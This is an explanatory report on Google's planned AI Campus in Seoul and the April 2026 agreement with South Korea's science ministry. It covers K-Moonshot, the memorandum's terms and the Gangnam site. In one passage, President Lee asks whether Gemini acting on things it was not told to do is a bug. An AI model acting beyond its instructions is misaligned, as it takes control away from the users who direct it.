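# Google's planned AI Campus in Seoul, announced in April 2026

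## Background: Google DeepMind and South Korea's AI plans before April 2026

Google says it will set up the AI Campus inside its Seoul offices, where Korean researchers are to work with Google's AI specialists and use its scientific models. The plan became public on 27 April 2026, when Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, met President Lee Jae Myung in Seoul.

### Google DeepMind and the AlphaGo match

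Google DeepMind is Google's AI research laboratory. Hassabis, a British computer scientist, started DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and others, according to City AM's *Google DeepMind partners with the government on AI innovation*. Google bought the company in 2014 and merged it with its other main AI research group, Google Brain, in 2023. Hassabis ran the combined laboratory until August 2026. In the Seoul plan, South Korea's science ministry signed its agreement with Google DeepMind, but the offices and the campus are Google's.

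DeepMind became famous in Korea in March 2016, when its program AlphaGo beat Lee Se-dol, one of the world's strongest Go players, 4–1 in Seoul. In Go, which Koreans call baduk, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround more territory than the opponent. The game allows far too many sequences of moves for a computer to check them all, so AlphaGo searched ahead only from moves that its neural networks picked out as promising. The networks, which were trained on human games and on games AlphaGo played against itself, also judged positions.

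In the Korea Times report *Google to open AI campus in Korea*, Yi (2026) dates the modern era of AI from that match. That is generous, since neural networks had overtaken older methods of image recognition some years before. But the match was played in Seoul, against a Korean champion, at a game Koreans follow closely, and both sides still invoke it. Hassabis came to Korea in April 2026 to mark the tenth anniversary. He gave the president a Go board that he and Lee Se-dol had signed, and he signed the agreement with the ministry at the Four Seasons Hotel, where the match took place. In remarks relayed by the ministry, he called Korea "a very special place for Google". The anniversary explains the timing of the visit well, but what Korea wanted from it had more to do with plans the government had drawn up over the preceding months.

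### The aim of ranking among the top three AI powers

Lee Jae Myung took office in June 2025 and made AI a central part of his science policy. His government adopted a national project to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. The United States and China are usually considered the top two, so in practice the government is aiming for third place. According to Asia Business Daily, it also created a new post in the presidential office, the Chief of Future AI Planning, and raised the science ministry to deputy-prime-minister level for the first time in 17 years.

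The official source for the goal is the National AI Strategy Committee's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), an AI action plan for 2026 to 2028. It contains 99 tasks and 326 recommendations to ministries, most of them with a deadline. The science ministry is responsible for 121 of the recommendations and is to obtain at least 50,000 advanced GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models, by the end of 2028. Korea is to lead the world by 2030 in "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. The committee also wanted a national research institute for superintelligence by the end of 2026. Lee In-hee (2026) reported in *AI 3대 강국 도약 목표…5년간 R&D 200조 투자* that the government repeated the top-three goal in June 2026 in a new five-year science plan, along with more than 200 trillion won of research spending. That sum covers research and development in general, not AI alone.

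A foreign company fits into this programme a little awkwardly. The committee wants Korea to have its own world-class general-purpose model, and in the section on cybersecurity it calls for an end to technological dependence on big foreign companies' language models. But it also wants the new science institutions to work with partners abroad. The government seems to have settled on building Korean models while using foreign tools where those are more advanced.

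### K-Moonshot: targets, missions and money

K-Moonshot is the Ministry of Science and ICT's programme to speed up research with AI and direct it at 12 national missions. The ministry set out the programme on 25 February 2026 in a draft strategy, *AI시대 과학기술 경쟁력 대도약을 위한 K-문샷 추진전략(안)* (2026). The programme is based on the view that Korea does strong research in fields such as biology and semiconductors, but that its research data are scarce and fragmented, and its companies, universities and state institutes do not work together enough.

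As a remedy, the ministry plans to pool data from 23 government-funded institutes and other public research bodies, and to reserve more than 8,000 GPUs for science. That number would include about 30% of the 8,500 GPUs in the country's sixth supercomputer and at least 3,000 from a separate government purchase. The ministry also wants AI models for particular sciences, and laboratories where robots run experiments around the clock. A new body, the National AI for Science Center (NAIS), would run the shared platform. The action plan had called for such a body by the end of March 2026, but as of late April it was due to open in May.

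The ministry wants to double research productivity by 2030 and complete the programme's 12 missions by 2035. Yi describes the first target differently, as raising research productivity to the fifth-highest level in the world. In its strategy, the ministry uses a narrower measure, Korea's share of the most-cited 1% of scientific papers. It aims to raise this share from 4.1% in 2023 to 8.2% in 2030, roughly the level of fifth place. Because the share doesn't measure output per researcher or per won, Korea could meet the target by employing more scientists, without any one of them becoming more productive. Papers also need time to collect citations, so much of the work that decides the 2030 figure will have to be published well before then.

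The ministry took the idea partly from the US government's Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025 and aims to double American research productivity within ten years. It also looked at Japan's Moonshot programme of 2018 and Korea's own G7 Project, which ran from 1992 to 2001. The G7 Project cost about 3.6 trillion won, more than half of it from companies, and the ministry credits it with a Korean high-speed train and the first commercial CDMA mobile network.

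To find missions, the ministry asked public institutes for proposals and held an open contest that drew 1,786 ideas. Ministers settled the final list on 11 March 2026, according to the Asia Business Daily article *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon*. The table lists each mission with the main goal the ministry gave it in February.

| Field | Mission | Main goal, for 2035 unless another year is given |
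|---|---|---|
| Advanced biology | Develop new drugs more than ten times faster | Ten blockbuster drugs developed with AI |
| Advanced biology | Bring brain implants to market | Treatments for blindness, dementia and depression |
| Future energy | Ships powered by small modular reactors | Full design finished and construction begun |
| Future energy | A small Korean fusion reactor | Demonstration of electricity generation |
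| Future energy | Affordable, very efficient solar modules | Cells of 35% efficiency in storage systems and building microgrids |
| Physical AI | Humanoid robots | Robots that live alongside people |
| Physical AI | Korean general-purpose models and computing platforms for robots | Use across industry and daily life |
| Space | Data centres in orbit | Launch and trial service |
| Materials | Security of supply in rare earths | Replacement of heavy rare earths by 2030, sharp cuts in light ones by 2033 |
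| AI scientist | A world-class AI scientist | Fully autonomous scientific discovery |
| Semiconductors | Fast, low-power AI accelerators | New chips for very large models and for devices |
| Quantum | An error-corrected quantum computer | 1,000 industrial problems solved with quantum computing and AI |

The missions differ greatly, since engineers can finish a ship design by a set date but "fully autonomous scientific discovery" has no agreed test. The AI scientist mission offers Google the most obvious opening, because the ministry intends to bring in private companies' tools for it while Korean institutes develop their own over the longer term. The same strategy lists Google's AlphaFold 3 and its weather model GraphCast as examples of large technology companies entering the scientific AI market with superior technology and capital. Two months later, the ministry signed an agreement with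 Google DeepMind, the laboratory that developed both.

K-Moonshot has no published total budget. In the strategy, the ministry planned to fund it by drawing on whatever it could: part of the state institutes' strategic research money, existing programmes in other ministries, and new projects to enter the 2027 budget. Money Today's *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government* (2026) puts the science ministry's whole budget at 29.6 trillion won in the draft that the cabinet approved on 1 September 2026, including about 9.4 trillion for AI, but gives no separate sum for K-Moonshot. The ministry planned to spend roughly 250 billion won in 2027 on one of the missions, AI drug development, according to Song (2026), in *과기정통부, 내년 AI 신약 개발에 2500억 투입…개발기간 90% 단축*. That figure is a poor basis for estimating the cost of all twelve missions, which include projects as different as a fusion reactor and a set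 of software agents.

Under this funding arrangement, each mission's programme director depends on other people's budgets. In February the ministry proposed a special law to strengthen the directors' position. In June the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a state research body, was still urging a law that would guarantee the directors priority in the budget, Herald Business reported. Ministers approved a roadmap for the whole programme in September (Song, November 2026, *과기정통부, 'K문샷 정책 세미나' 개최…“AI 활용 제도·인프라 전폭 지원”*).

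### Who decides what

President Lee sets the overall direction and receives visitors of Hassabis's rank at Cheong Wa Dae, the presidential office, also known as the Blue House. According to Yi, he had already met several other business leaders with a stake in AI before Hassabis, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Masayoshi Son of the investment group SoftBank, and Larry Fink of the asset manager BlackRock.

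Kim Yong-beom, the president's chief of staff for policy, gave the first public account of the meeting with Hassabis, including the request for researchers. Kim advises the president and speaks for the office but does not run a ministry.

Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, leads the ministry's side of the work. (Some English-language reports spell his surname Baek or Paik.) He chairs the meeting of ministers that approved the 12 missions and, under the February strategy, heads the K-Moonshot task force. Each mission has its own programme director, who can plan projects, change their aims and decide whether they go on to the next stage. Bae signed the agreement with Google DeepMind, so his ministry is responsible for turning the cooperation into projects, regardless of what the president's office may have asked for in conversation.

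### What a memorandum of understanding binds its parties to

Bae and Hassabis signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a written statement of what two parties intend to do together. An MOU normally creates no legal duty to carry out the cooperation, so neither side owes the other money or staff, and neither can sue if the other does less than it hoped. Courts decide whether an MOU is binding by looking at its wording and what the parties meant, not just its title. An otherwise non-binding MOU may contain binding clauses, for example on confidentiality or on who owns joint results.

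The parties keep to such a paper mostly to protect their reputations. A minister and a chief executive have shaken hands in front of cameras, and both would look foolish if nothing followed. Officials and researchers also gain a reason to meet and a list of subjects to discuss, in this case joint research on AI in science, the development of AI skills, and responsible use of AI. The list includes no quantities or dates. If a Korean hospital wanted to share patient data with Google, or a university wanted guaranteed computing time, the parties would ordinarily need a separate contract.

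The science ministry was using MOUs freely at the time. Its February plan for recruiting companies to K-Moonshot called for a survey of interest, a letter of intent and then an MOU before work on the missions began. By 11 March, 161 companies had said they were willing to cooperate, Asia Business Daily reported. In December 2025, the US energy department had signed MOUs for the Genesis Mission with 24 companies and non-profit organisations, including Google. An MOU with a government science programme was therefore not unusual for Google by April, and it gives little indication of how much work will follow.

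### National Partnerships for AI

The Korean agreement is part of a programme that Google DeepMind runs in several countries. *National Partnerships for AI* describes the programme as a way to give governments wider access to the company's models, research and expertise. The company names public services, science, education and security as the main areas of work, and says it adapts each partnership to the country. It also says it supports national ambitions that fit its own mission and principles, which leaves it some choice over what it will help with.

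Google DeepMind formed partnerships with Britain and India before Korea. On 10 December 2025, it announced a partnership with the British government on science and clean energy (Kahn, 2025, *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*). It announced the Indian partnership on 18 February 2026, during the global AI summit that India was hosting. *Accelerating discovery in India through AI-powered science and education* (Hassabis, Ibrahim and Kohli, 2026) presented this partnership as building on Google DeepMind's work with the American and British governments.

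The partnership in India gives a fair idea of what a partner country could expect. Google DeepMind, Google Research and Google's charitable arm, Google.org, agreed to work with a national research foundation. They offered Indian scientists access to models including AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of DNA mutations, and AI co-scientist, which helps researchers form hypotheses. They also promised training, mentoring and hackathons. On the same day, Google.org opened a $30 million fund for AI in science to applicants from any country. Much of the partnership concerned schools, including AI assistants for teachers and interactive versions of two million textbooks.

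Google's offer to Korea two months later included several of the same scientific tools as its offer to India, but much less about schools. It also included a campus, which Hassabis and his colleagues had not announced for India.

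## The announcement of 27 April 2026: what each side said

Three statements on 27 April 2026 mentioned Google's campus. Kim Yong-beom briefed reporters at Cheong Wa Dae, the science ministry announced its agreement with Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind posted on its website. Only Kim gave an opening date or called the campus a first. Much of that day's news coverage relied on him.

### The order of events

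Hassabis met President Lee at 3 p.m., according to *President Lee meets with CEO Hassabis of Google Deep Mind in Seoul*, a Diplomacy Journal article by Lee Sung Jun that seems to follow Kim's briefing closely. Hassabis brought Wilson White, Google's global head of public policy, and Yoon Koo, the head of Google Korea. The Asia Business Daily, in *President Lee*, listed Kim, senior presidential secretary for AI planning Ha Jung-woo, and Bae Kyung-hoon among the officials present. Bae, the minister who signed the MOU later that day, had therefore heard the president's requests himself.

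After the meeting, Kim told the press that Google would open the campus within the year, as a place where leading Korean scientists could do joint research using Google's newest models. He attributed the visits of so many AI executives to Korea's chips, factories, infrastructure and skilled people. He also said the meeting was "completely unrelated" to Google Maps. Google and successive Korean governments had argued for years over whether the company could take detailed map data out of the country.

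Hassabis then went to the Four Seasons Hotel and signed the MOU with Bae. When Yi updated the story at 6.05 p.m., it included a photograph of the two men shaking hands, each with a copy of the agreement.

IANS's *S. Korea's President Lee, Google DeepMind CEO discuss responsible use of AI*, which draws on the Korean news agency Yonhap, places the signing before the meeting with the president, almost certainly by mistake. Lee Sung Jun and The Asia Business Daily both reported Kim's briefing when the signing was still to come, and The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT and Google DeepMind Join Forces for "K-Moonshot"* also puts the meeting first. Kim was therefore describing an agreement that had not yet been signed, which is one reason to be careful with his account of what it contained.

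After the ceremony, the ministry and Google DeepMind held a discussion with four Korean specialists. Seok Chaok of Seoul National University and Kim Wooyeon of KAIST, a science and technology university, both work on biology and new drugs. The other two were the director of NAIS and the chief technology officer of AIM Intelligence, an AI safety company.

### What the MOU covers

The text of the MOU does not appear to be public. The fullest account of its contents is the ministry's announcement, as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT and Google DeepMind Partner on 'K-Moonshot'*. According to that announcement, the MOU has three parts: joint research, training, and the responsible use of AI.

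The research part covers life sciences, weather and climate, and "AI scientists", meaning systems that do some research work themselves. The ministry wants NAIS to be the centre for joint projects and researcher exchanges. The two sides also plan to develop and check AI models and tools, use scientific data, and cooperate on the ministry's hubs for AI in biology. For training, they are to look for internships for Korean students. The third part is mainly research on AI safety.

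At the ceremony, Hassabis described the research part more modestly, as making scientific progress by sharing Google's models with leading Korean institutions. Joint research could involve much more than that, since a Korean laboratory can use a Google model without anyone from Google taking part. The ministry's list could cover both, and neither side named a particular project.

The ministry and Google DeepMind agreed to form a joint working group to turn the list into projects. They planned to meet by video every quarter and in person once a year. That is a fairly light schedule for cooperation meant to support K-Moonshot, which has a 2030 target, though scientists working together would presumably talk more often than the officials.

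The ministry's announcement does not mention one subject on the planned agenda. Before the visit, *'AlphaGo Father' CEO Hassabis Visits Korea* (The Asia Business Daily, 2026) reported that the two sides would share lessons from Google's development of its own models, to help the government select and support independent Korean ones. They may have discussed this in private. But Google sells Gemini, its family of general-purpose models, to Korean companies, so it has an obvious commercial reason to prefer helping Korean scientists use its tools over helping Korean competitors replace them.

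### Whether the campus is in the MOU

Reuters, citing Kim, reported that the ministry and the company had signed a memorandum "on the campus" (Kim and Jin, 2026, *Google to build AI campus in South Korea, presidential office says*). On that reading, the campus is the main subject of the MOU. Financial News similarly wrote that Google planned to establish the campus through the MOU (*Hassabis*, 2026).

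Other reports of Kim's briefing present the MOU and the campus separately. In Lee Sung Jun's report, Kim said that the ministry and Google DeepMind would sign an MOU to support their work on K-Moonshot, and that "in addition" Google had decided to open a campus. The regulatory news service MLex, summarising the official text of the briefing in *South Korean president urges global AI norms, deepens ties with DeepMind* (2026), also described the MOU as supporting the scientific cooperation and the campus as a further plan.

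The ministry's announcement falls between these readings. The ministry lists the campus under training and says Google will establish it to support the internships and to expand its work with universities, researchers and startups. KPL's *Republic of Korea partners with Google DeepMind for AI-led science innovation project* (2026), a Yonhap report republished by the Lao news agency, also includes the campus among the measures for AI talent. But an announcement about an agreement can include plans that are not in the agreement itself.

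Most likely, the campus is Google's own project, which the company and the government announced alongside the MOU, and Reuters shortened Kim's remarks too much. The choice of signatory supports this, because Google DeepMind signed the MOU, while Google is to set up the campus in its own offices. The MOU may still mention the campus in its section on training. That would probably not oblige Google to build it, but it would give the joint working group a clear reason to ask about the plan every quarter.

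### Four claims about the campus

Google DeepMind's *Announcing our partnership with the Republic of Korea* (2026), the company's main written statement, described the campus as a hub where Korean academia and research institutions would work with Google's AI experts. It gave no opening date, did not call the campus a first, and did not mention startups in describing it.

Google was less reserved two days later at Google for Korea, its annual event in Seoul. DigitalToday (2026), a Korean technology news site, reported that Google planned to set up the campus within the year for Korean partners, academia and startups. The science ministry had also come to use the 2026 date by 28 April, when it gave further details of the campus, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Why Google DeepMind Is Building Its First Overseas 'AI Campus' in Korea*.

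| Claim | Kim's briefing, 27 April | Science ministry | Google DeepMind's post, 27 April | Google's event, 29 April, as reported by DigitalToday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens within 2026 | Yes | Not in reports of the MOU announcement, but yes on 28 April | No date | Yes |
| First of its kind | Yes, but reports differ on the wording | No such claim in reports of the MOU announcement | No such claim | First outside Britain |
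| Links with startups | Yes | Yes | Not in the description of the campus | Yes |
| Links with academia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every source supports the link with academia, the only one of the four claims that Google DeepMind included in its own post. The link with startups is nearly as well supported, since Kim, the ministry and Google's staff at the event all mentioned it. Startups may be missing from the post's description of the campus because the post was about science.

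The opening date is a little less firm. Google appears to have accepted it in public by 29 April, but the company could drop a remark made at an event more easily than a date on its website. Its post would still be accurate if the opening were delayed until 2027.

The claim that the campus is a first is the least reliable, because the reports disagree on what Kim said. In two reports, one by Kim and Jin and the other by Lee Sung Jun, he called it the first of its kind in the world. The Asia Business Daily quoted him as saying it would be the first outside the United Kingdom, which implies an earlier British one. One version of Yi's story includes the worldwide claim, but the version updated at 6.05 p.m. does not.

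### International rules, jobs and basic income

President Lee spent much of the meeting on the risks of AI. He told Hassabis that Korea was investing heavily in it, but that nobody could be sure it would only improve human welfare, and that it might lead to attacks on people or threaten peace. He said he often used Gemini, and asked whether it was a bug when the program did things it had not been told to do.

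Hassabis answered that a model can go in a slightly different direction if its instructions are not precise, and that developers need to build in guardrails. This was a mild answer, since models sometimes depart from clear instructions too. According to Lee Sung Jun, Hassabis went further elsewhere in the conversation, warning that people could use AI maliciously and that AI able to make its own decisions would bring dangers of its own.

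The president said the world needed more international standards for safe AI. Hassabis agreed, but said they were hard to establish because competition between companies and the technological rivalry between the United States and China were both growing. He thought a smaller group of countries should urgently start work on a broader framework and on safety measures. Yi listed these countries as Korea, the United Kingdom and Singapore. Lee Sung Jun listed the United States instead of the United Kingdom, but Yi's version makes more sense because Hassabis had just described American rivalry with China as part of the problem.

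Such a group could agree on how to test models and share the results. It would have much less power over the mostly American and Chinese companies that build the most advanced models. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because its headquarters are in London, though its parent company is in California.

Hassabis also predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he described as AI able to perform all human cognitive tasks, would arrive within five years, possibly by 2030. At the signing he said AGI's impact would be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution and would come ten times faster. The president raised its effect on jobs. Hassabis said this was hard to predict, but that the world needed a new economic model with a different idea of work and some redistribution of wealth.

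Kim and Jin reported that the president raised the need for a "base wage" for people who lose their jobs to AI. The other accounts speak of basic income, which a government pays to everyone, whether or not they have work. Kim's words, as quoted in ANKASAM's *Lee, DeepMind CEO discuss AI future, guardrails after AlphaGo decade*, an extract from a Korea Herald story, support the basic income version. Kim said the president mentioned that he had long raised the idea, and asked whether AI had now made it necessary.

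According to Kim, Hassabis agreed that basic income was necessary and added that the state might also provide housing, education, transport and health care, while keeping some principles of the capital market. Another idea was to use the productivity gained from robots to support the workers who train them. Kim relayed these remarks to the public, and Google DeepMind did not mention basic income in its post. The president had argued for the policy for two decades, so his office had good reason to pass on a famous scientist's support for it, and Hassabis may well have put it more cautiously than Kim reported.

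The president also asked DeepMind to become a core partner in a "Global AI Hub", which Korea wants to set up with international organisations including the World Health Organization and the UN Development Programme. Hassabis praised the idea and said Google would look for ways to take part. The hub is a separate plan from the campus, although Kim and Jin quoted Hassabis as speaking of internships "at our AI hub", by which he apparently meant the campus.

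### The Korean AI Safety Institute and the Seoul commitments

Google DeepMind promised in its post to work with the Korean AI Safety Institute (AISI) on research and best practices. The ministry said the two sides would jointly research safety frameworks (a company's rules for handling dangerous abilities in its models) and the safeguards built into the models, and would discuss testing methods with the institute. DigitalToday reported that safety cooperation was part of the agreement itself, so the status of that cooperation is clearer than that of the campus.

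In its post, Google DeepMind tied this work to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it had made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies initially signed the commitments, including Google, Samsung Electronics and the Korean internet company Naver. Each promised to decide what level of severe risk from its most advanced models would be intolerable, to explain how it would stay below that level, and not to develop or release a model if it could not. They also promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The commitments are voluntary, and no regulator can enforce them.

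Bae had also been at the Seoul summit, as head of LG's AI research institute, which agreed that week to build an online course on AI ethics with UNESCO (LG, 2024). At the signing, now as minister, he argued for safety research by pointing to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, as a sign of how far AI had moved into hacking and computer security. He said he hoped for joint research with Google DeepMind to keep the use of AI safe.

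The new cooperation goes beyond the 2024 commitments in one respect, by naming a Korean public body, AISI, as a partner. AISI did not yet exist when the companies made those commitments in Seoul, and the commitments gave it no right to test anyone's models. But neither the ministry nor Google DeepMind announced that the institute would get access to Google's models before release. Without such access, its staff can help design tests and study released models, but they cannot warn anyone about a dangerous model before the public has it. Early access will probably matter more to the cooperation's success than the number of joint papers.

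### Meetings with Samsung, SK, Hyundai and LG

At the signing, Hassabis said he would also meet Samsung Electronics, SK hynix, Hyundai Motor, Boston Dynamics and LG Electronics during his visit. He wanted to deepen Google DeepMind's partnerships with Korean companies and start new joint projects. He explained that AI models need Korea's manufacturing and hardware to create value in the real world, as quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *'AlphaGo' CEO Hassabis Holds Consecutive Meetings*.

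Hassabis met the heads of Korea's top four business groups on 28 April. According to business sources cited in Financial News's *Hassabis Meets Heads of Korea's Top Four Conglomerates to Discuss Expanding Cooperation* (2026), he saw Hyundai's chairman in the morning, had lunch at LG's headquarters, reached Samsung's offices at about 3 p.m. and dined with SK's chairman. The meetings were private, and he walked past reporters at Samsung without answering their questions.

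| Group | Whom Hassabis met | Reported or presumed subject | Business with Google already under way or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai | Chung Euisun, chairman | Robots and AI | Google's robotics model in Atlas, the humanoid robot made by Hyundai's subsidiary Boston Dynamics |
| LG | Koo Kwang-mo, chairman, with the heads of LG Electronics and LG's AI research institute | AI in home appliances and other devices | Gemini in the call assistant of LG Uplus, a phone company |
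| Samsung | Lee Jae-yong, chairman, with the head of its devices division | Better AI models, and cooperation beyond phones | Gemini in Galaxy phones, and a headset that runs Google's software |
| SK | Chey Tae-won, chairman, with the chief executive of SK hynix | Memory chips for AI | SK hynix memory in Google's own AI chips |

The third column is mostly guesswork by people who were not in the meetings. Observers quoted in the Miami Herald's *Google DeepMind CEO meets South Korean business leaders* (2026) thought Hassabis wanted a steady supply of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to AI processors quickly. That is plausible, since Samsung and SK hynix both make it and Google needs a lot of it. But no report from the visit mentions a new supply contract, or any other signed deal with any of the four groups.

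The partnership with Hyundai was already in place when Hassabis arrived. Google DeepMind and Boston Dynamics had announced it in January at CES, the technology fair in Las Vegas. The companies aim to have Atlas working in Hyundai's American factories in 2028. At the event on 29 April, Google showed a video of its newer robotics model being used in Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot.

Google held a closed breakfast meeting that morning with 17 companies, including Hyundai, the travel company Yanolja and the retailer GS Retail, according to Financial News' *Korea Has the Potential to Become a Global Hub* (2026). Karim Ayoub, a vice-president of Google DeepMind, spoke about how to use AI models efficiently. Park Min-jun, who runs the Korean company Wrtn AX, concluded that companies should set up their systems so that they can swap models. GS Retail's chief executive wanted to know how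 to change many parts of the business on a limited budget.

Google made some small launches at the event. It started an AI training programme called AI Ollim and, with the education company YBMnet, added practice tests for the TOEIC English exam to Gemini. It also described work in progress with Kakao, which runs Korea's main messaging app, and with the film and television company CJ ENM.

A larger agreement followed in July, when Samsung's devices division announced it would adopt Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI platform for companies. A Google speaker quoted in The Korea Times (2026) said Samsung was preparing its data and infrastructure for AI agents that would manage complex corporate workflows. The head of the division had attended the April meeting with Hassabis, but neither company is known to have linked the deal to that meeting. Samsung had been a large Google customer since 2024.

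## The site in Gangnam and the claim to be Google's first AI campus

On 28 April, a day after Kim Yong-beom's briefing, the science ministry said Google would completely remodel its Startup Campus to house the AI campus, The Asia Business Daily reported. The Startup Campus is a space for young companies in Seoul's Gangnam district. The ministry put the site at about 2,000 square metres. Kim and Jin had written that South Korea and Google agreed to "build" a campus, but by the ministry's account Google only has to refit premises it already had.

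Those premises are on the second basement level of Autoway Tower, near Samseong station, according to *Hello Seoul*, Google for Startups' guide for visitors and members. At ordinary office densities, 2,000 square metres would hold perhaps 150 to 200 desks, and fewer if Google keeps a hall for events. That is plenty of room for a small group of Google researchers and their Korean partners, though "campus" may suggest something bigger.

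### Whether the ministry and Google mean the same premises

Google DeepMind described the campus on 27 April as "an AI-focused facility within its Seoul offices", but gave no address or size. This description doesn't clearly refer to the Startup Campus, which is in Autoway Tower at 417 Yeongdong-daero. The only Seoul address in *Our locations*, Google's list of its offices, is the 22nd floor of the Gangnam Finance Centre at 152 Teheran-ro. Both buildings are in Gangnam, so a news report that puts the campus "in Gangnam" could refer to either.

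The two descriptions probably still refer to the same place. Google's list leaves out Autoway Tower, where the company had run a site since 2015, so it is a poor guide to what Google might loosely call its Seoul offices. The size also fits. AP's *Google opens its first Asia startup campus in Seoul* (2015) gave the floor area of the new Startup Campus as 2,000 square metres, the same figure the ministry used 11 years later, so the ministry seems to have meant the whole of the old site.

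The ministry is also unlikely to have announced a complete remodelling of Google's property unless Google had told it of the plan. Its account is much more specific than Google DeepMind's post, which doesn't contradict it. Google could still put some of the work on the 22nd floor of its main office, but on the available evidence Autoway Tower is the most likely site for the AI Campus.

### The Startup Campus from 2015 to 2025

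Google opened the Startup Campus in May 2015. It was the company's third such site, after London and Tel Aviv, and its first in Asia. Google said it chose Seoul for its flourishing startup scene and because so many Koreans used smartphones, AP reported. It planned events for technology startups and for women raising children while running a company.

Anyone who joined the campus could use its café and garden, and the public could come in until 9 p.m. on weekdays. Google reserved seats and meeting rooms for selected companies that had been through its programmes. These programmes, which included an AI Academy and an AI Startup School, gave companies technical mentoring and cloud computing. By 2024 the campus had more than 42,000 members, although most of them can't have been regular visitors to a space of that size.

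Google closed the site in 2020 because of Covid-19 and reopened it on 29 June 2022. During the closure it moved all the campus's programmes online, and in 2021 it partnered with the startup investor SparkLabs and an innovation centre in Incheon to reach founders outside Seoul. Google Korea reported in its post on the reopening that seven of the 15 companies in a new sales course came from outside the capital. The company was also planning a recording studio and a mentoring scheme for women founders.

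Google has published figures several times for the companies it supported through the campus. The latest are in Asia Business Daily's *Google Startup Campus Marks 10th Anniversary, Attracts 1.4 Trillion Won in Investments*, a report on the June 2025 anniversary event.

| Date of the count | Startups supported since 2015 | Investment they had raised | Jobs they had created |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | More than 100 | 512.9 billion won | More than 3,300 |
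| End of 2022 | No figure | 706 billion won | More than 3,700 |
| June 2025 | More than 200 | About 1.4 trillion won | 5,136 |

By the last count, the average company had raised about 7 billion won and created some 25 jobs. A few very successful companies may have raised these averages well above what most achieved, but Google didn't publish the spread. The totals also don't measure the effect of the campus itself, because Google selected the companies for its programmes, presumably choosing promising ones, and some would have found investors anyway. The figures do show that the Startup Campus was a busy part of the Korean startup scene less than a year before Google paused it.

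### The pause in March 2026 and what founders lost

Google paused the Startup Campus on 13 March 2026, about six weeks before Hassabis met President Lee. In a notice to members, Google for Startups called the pause temporary and said it was changing its strategy "to focus on delivering global programs and resources for startups". It promised news of its "next chapter" soon and did not mention an AI campus, Google DeepMind or remodelling.

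Google may well have had the new plan in mind by then, since six weeks is a short time for a large company to empty a site, choose a new purpose for it and agree the announcement with a government. But the reason in the notice would fit an ordinary closure just as well, and Google had already closed startup campuses elsewhere. It shut its seven-storey London campus for good after the pandemic, also calling the move "a new chapter" and saying it could support British founders without a physical space, according to City AM's *Google Campus closes in the end of an era*.

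Google then announced in 2025 that it would close its Madrid campus after ten years, according to a brief newsletter item, This Week in Coworking's *Google Campus closure sparks local infrastructure debate* (2025). In June 2025 Google was running six startup campuses, in Seoul, Madrid, Warsaw, São Paulo, Tel Aviv and Tokyo. Nine months later it had paused one and announced the closure of another. So Google was probably cutting back on startup campuses anyway, and the AI Campus gave it a use for the premises in Seoul.

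Founders lost the building, along with a free place to sit, events to attend, and the chance of meeting an investor or another founder over coffee. They still had some help from Google, which had scheduled a ten-week accelerator, a course of intensive support for young companies, to run in Korea from April to July 2026. According to Google for Startups, the accelerator mixed online and in-person sessions, gave each company a technical mentor from Google, and took no shares in return. Eligible companies could also get cloud credits and free use of Google's AI chips.

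The accelerator is generous to the companies it accepts, but each round takes only ten to 15. They must be AI companies that have already made some progress, and most are at their first or second investment round. Applications for the 2026 round had closed on 2 March, 11 days before the pause. Someone with an idea but no company could have used the Startup Campus, but would not have qualified for the accelerator. Google had also supported startup spaces in Busan and Incheon, but these are of limited use to a founder living in Gangnam. Its Startup School, a training programme that it also took to Busan, reached far more people. Busan Metropolitan City counted 4,632 participants in two years.

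Under the new plan, according to the ministry, startups will instead work with Google DeepMind's researchers and Korean academics on large problems in the life sciences, weather and climate. For a young biotechnology company, regular contact with the people who build Google's scientific models could be much more useful than a free desk. But it is hard to see how WantedLab, a recruitment technology company whose chief executive spoke at the tenth-anniversary event, would fit into this work.

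Neither Google nor the ministry said in April how a startup would apply, how many could take part, or whether the café and open events would come back. If Google follows the ministry's plan, the site, which was once open to almost anyone interested in starting a company, will mainly serve scientists, with room for a few startups doing related work.

### The London AI Campus

Kim's worldwide claim is open to question because Google had already used the name. It opened an AI Campus in London on 27 November 2024, 17 months before the Seoul announcement, with the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, as its guest. Debbie Weinstein, then managing director of Google UK and Ireland, described it in *Google launches the London AI Campus* (2024) as a two-year educational pilot for sixth-form students, those in the last two years of school in England.

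The London AI Campus is in Somers Town, in the borough of Camden, close to Google's new building at King's Cross. Google developed it with Camden Council and Camden Learning, a local education partnership. The first group had 32 students aged 16 to 18, and Google gave preference to applicants from underrepresented groups, including those entitled to free school meals. The students were to learn about AI and machine learning, with mentors from Google and Google DeepMind, and work on projects in areas such as health, social science and the arts. Google planned to add out-of-school classes for other Camden students from the middle of 2025.

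At the launch, Google's charitable arm also gave £865,000 for AI education, but the money was for training teachers across Britain, not for the campus. The London AI Campus is a small local teaching project with no stated role in scientific research. It has little in common with the Seoul plan beyond the name and some mentors from the same laboratory.

The Asia Business Daily called the Seoul campus Google DeepMind's "first overseas" AI campus. That makes sense if "overseas" means outside the UK, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But Google is an American company, so its London AI Campus was already overseas. In the version of the Reuters report carried by GDN Online, Kim's claim was about "the US company", so the London campus counts against it.

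### The Singapore laboratory

Seoul is not Google DeepMind's first research site in Asia either. In November 2025 it announced a new one in Singapore, at Google's Asia-Pacific headquarters. The staff there were to include research scientists, software engineers and specialists in the effects of AI. Google said that Google DeepMind's staff in the region had more than doubled in a year.

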